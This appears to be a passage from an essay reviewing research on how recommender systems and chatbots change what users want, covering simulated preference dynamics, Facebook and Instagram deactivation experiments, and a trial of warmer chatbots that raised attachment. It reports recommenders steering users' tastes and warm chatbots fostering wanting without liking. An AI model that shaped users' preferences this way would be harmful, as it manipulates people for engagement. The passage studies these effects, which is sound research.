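Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows how each action will change the person. In practice, somebody has to model those changes. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned three effects from psychology into rules for how a recommender system's user might change. They describe the user's tastes as a list of numbers, q, and each item as a matching list, c. The more closely the two lists point in the same direction, the higher she rates the item.

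Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often:

change in q = a(c − q)

Under operant conditioning, her tastes move towards an item that she enjoys more than her recent average and away from one that disappoints her. Under hedonic adaptation, they return to a fixed starting point, q₀, whatever the system shows her:

change in q = a(q₀ − q)

The number a is again a speed. At a = 0.1, a tenth of the remaining gap closes in each round, so about half of the original gap is gone after seven rounds.

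This last equation is nearly the reverse of the adaptation model used for the worse service. In that model, the user's baseline follows her circumstances, so every cut eventually becomes normal. This equation instead has her tastes return to a fixed baseline, so adaptation undoes whatever influence the system had. A designer who used only this equation would be assuming that the system cannot change anyone for long. Curmei and colleagues also combine it with the other two effects, and find that it limits but does not stop the movement of people's tastes.

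Curmei and colleagues' simulations show why engagement can be a poor measure when tastes change. They measured engagement as the user's average rating and diversity as how evenly her viewing was spread across items. If tastes are fixed, a standard method that picks items at random but favours those with higher predicted ratings gives the best possible trade-off between the two. They then built a recommender that shows a user only items in the direction her tastes have just moved, which pushes her tastes further that way.

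With fixed tastes, the new recommender did worse than the standard one. With mere exposure at a = 0.1, it did better on both engagement and diversity. It did so by leading the user from one taste to the next, which Curmei and colleagues consider arguably undesirable. A company that compared the two systems by these measures would pick the new one without learning that it did more to change users' tastes.

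Operant conditioning produced a different problem, a cycle in which the user's preferences grew and then collapsed. When the simulated system always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating, the user liked it more and more until her expectations caught up. A slightly disappointing round then made her like it less. Her ratings fell faster than her expectations, so she kept being disappointed until she had almost no preferences left and the cycle could restart. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, and suggest that their formula may need changing. They didn't fit any of the three models to data from real users, so the simulations show what could happen under each rule but not how often it does.

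### What people charge to give up Facebook

Experiments with social media provide some evidence about real users. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who did so reported higher well-being, knew less about the news and spent more time with family and friends. After the experiment ended, they also used Facebook much less and put a lower value on having it.

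The fall in value resembles the gap between owners and buyers of mugs. Someone who uses Facebook every day counts losing it as a loss, while someone who has lived without it for a month may not. The lower price could therefore reflect a shift in people's baseline, but it could also reflect their learning from the experiment that they missed Facebook less than they had expected.

It's also unclear how much the change matters. Allcott, Braghieri and their co-authors conclude in the published paper that the usual measures, which rely on what people would pay or accept, may overstate Facebook's benefit to its users. In another version of the paper's summary, they judge that any bias is probably small compared with the large benefit that remains. On that reading, people still wanted Facebook a good deal, even after feeling better during a month without it.

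*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect on mood more precisely, using a much larger experiment. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. All spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and had agreed to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only.

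At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. People who had left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the one-week group, and those who had left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small. By comparison, the average psychological treatment in one meta-analysis improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

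Other apps took up all the time people saved by leaving Instagram and most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, so the study compares social media with other apps more than with life offline. It also excluded anyone who wanted more than 25 dollars a week to leave. These people's choices might differ most from their feelings.

Together, the experiments show that people can demand money to give something up and then feel slightly better without it. A learner that inferred users' values from the prices they asked would keep them on the platform, while one that relied on their moods would steer them off it. Like the colostomy patients, these users may want things besides a better mood, such as the news and contact with others.

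### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Conversations with AI systems can also change what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same language model by directly adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, and the warmest joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. Each participant got one version, chosen at random.

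After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions had fallen and ratings of the colder ones had risen by about as much, so people seem to have adjusted to both. They found the warmer and colder versions about equally helpful throughout.

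Developers often train on preferences from single conversations, where warmth has its greatest advantage. If they had collected the same ratings after a month, they would have had much less reason to make their models warmer.

Participants enjoyed the warm versions less over time but became more reluctant to lose them. On average, their weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. Warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health or social lives.

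Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting no longer matching liking, as can happen in addiction, although they stress that the effect was much milder. Loss aversion may explain part of the result, since most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a quarter of participants would show this pattern by chance if their wanting and liking were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who also discussed personal and emotional topics instead of politics.

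The trial doesn't show which version people would choose after using both, because each participant used only one. Researchers could give people a month with each version and then let them choose which to keep. They would have to vary which version came first, since a month with the first would set the baseline for judging the second.
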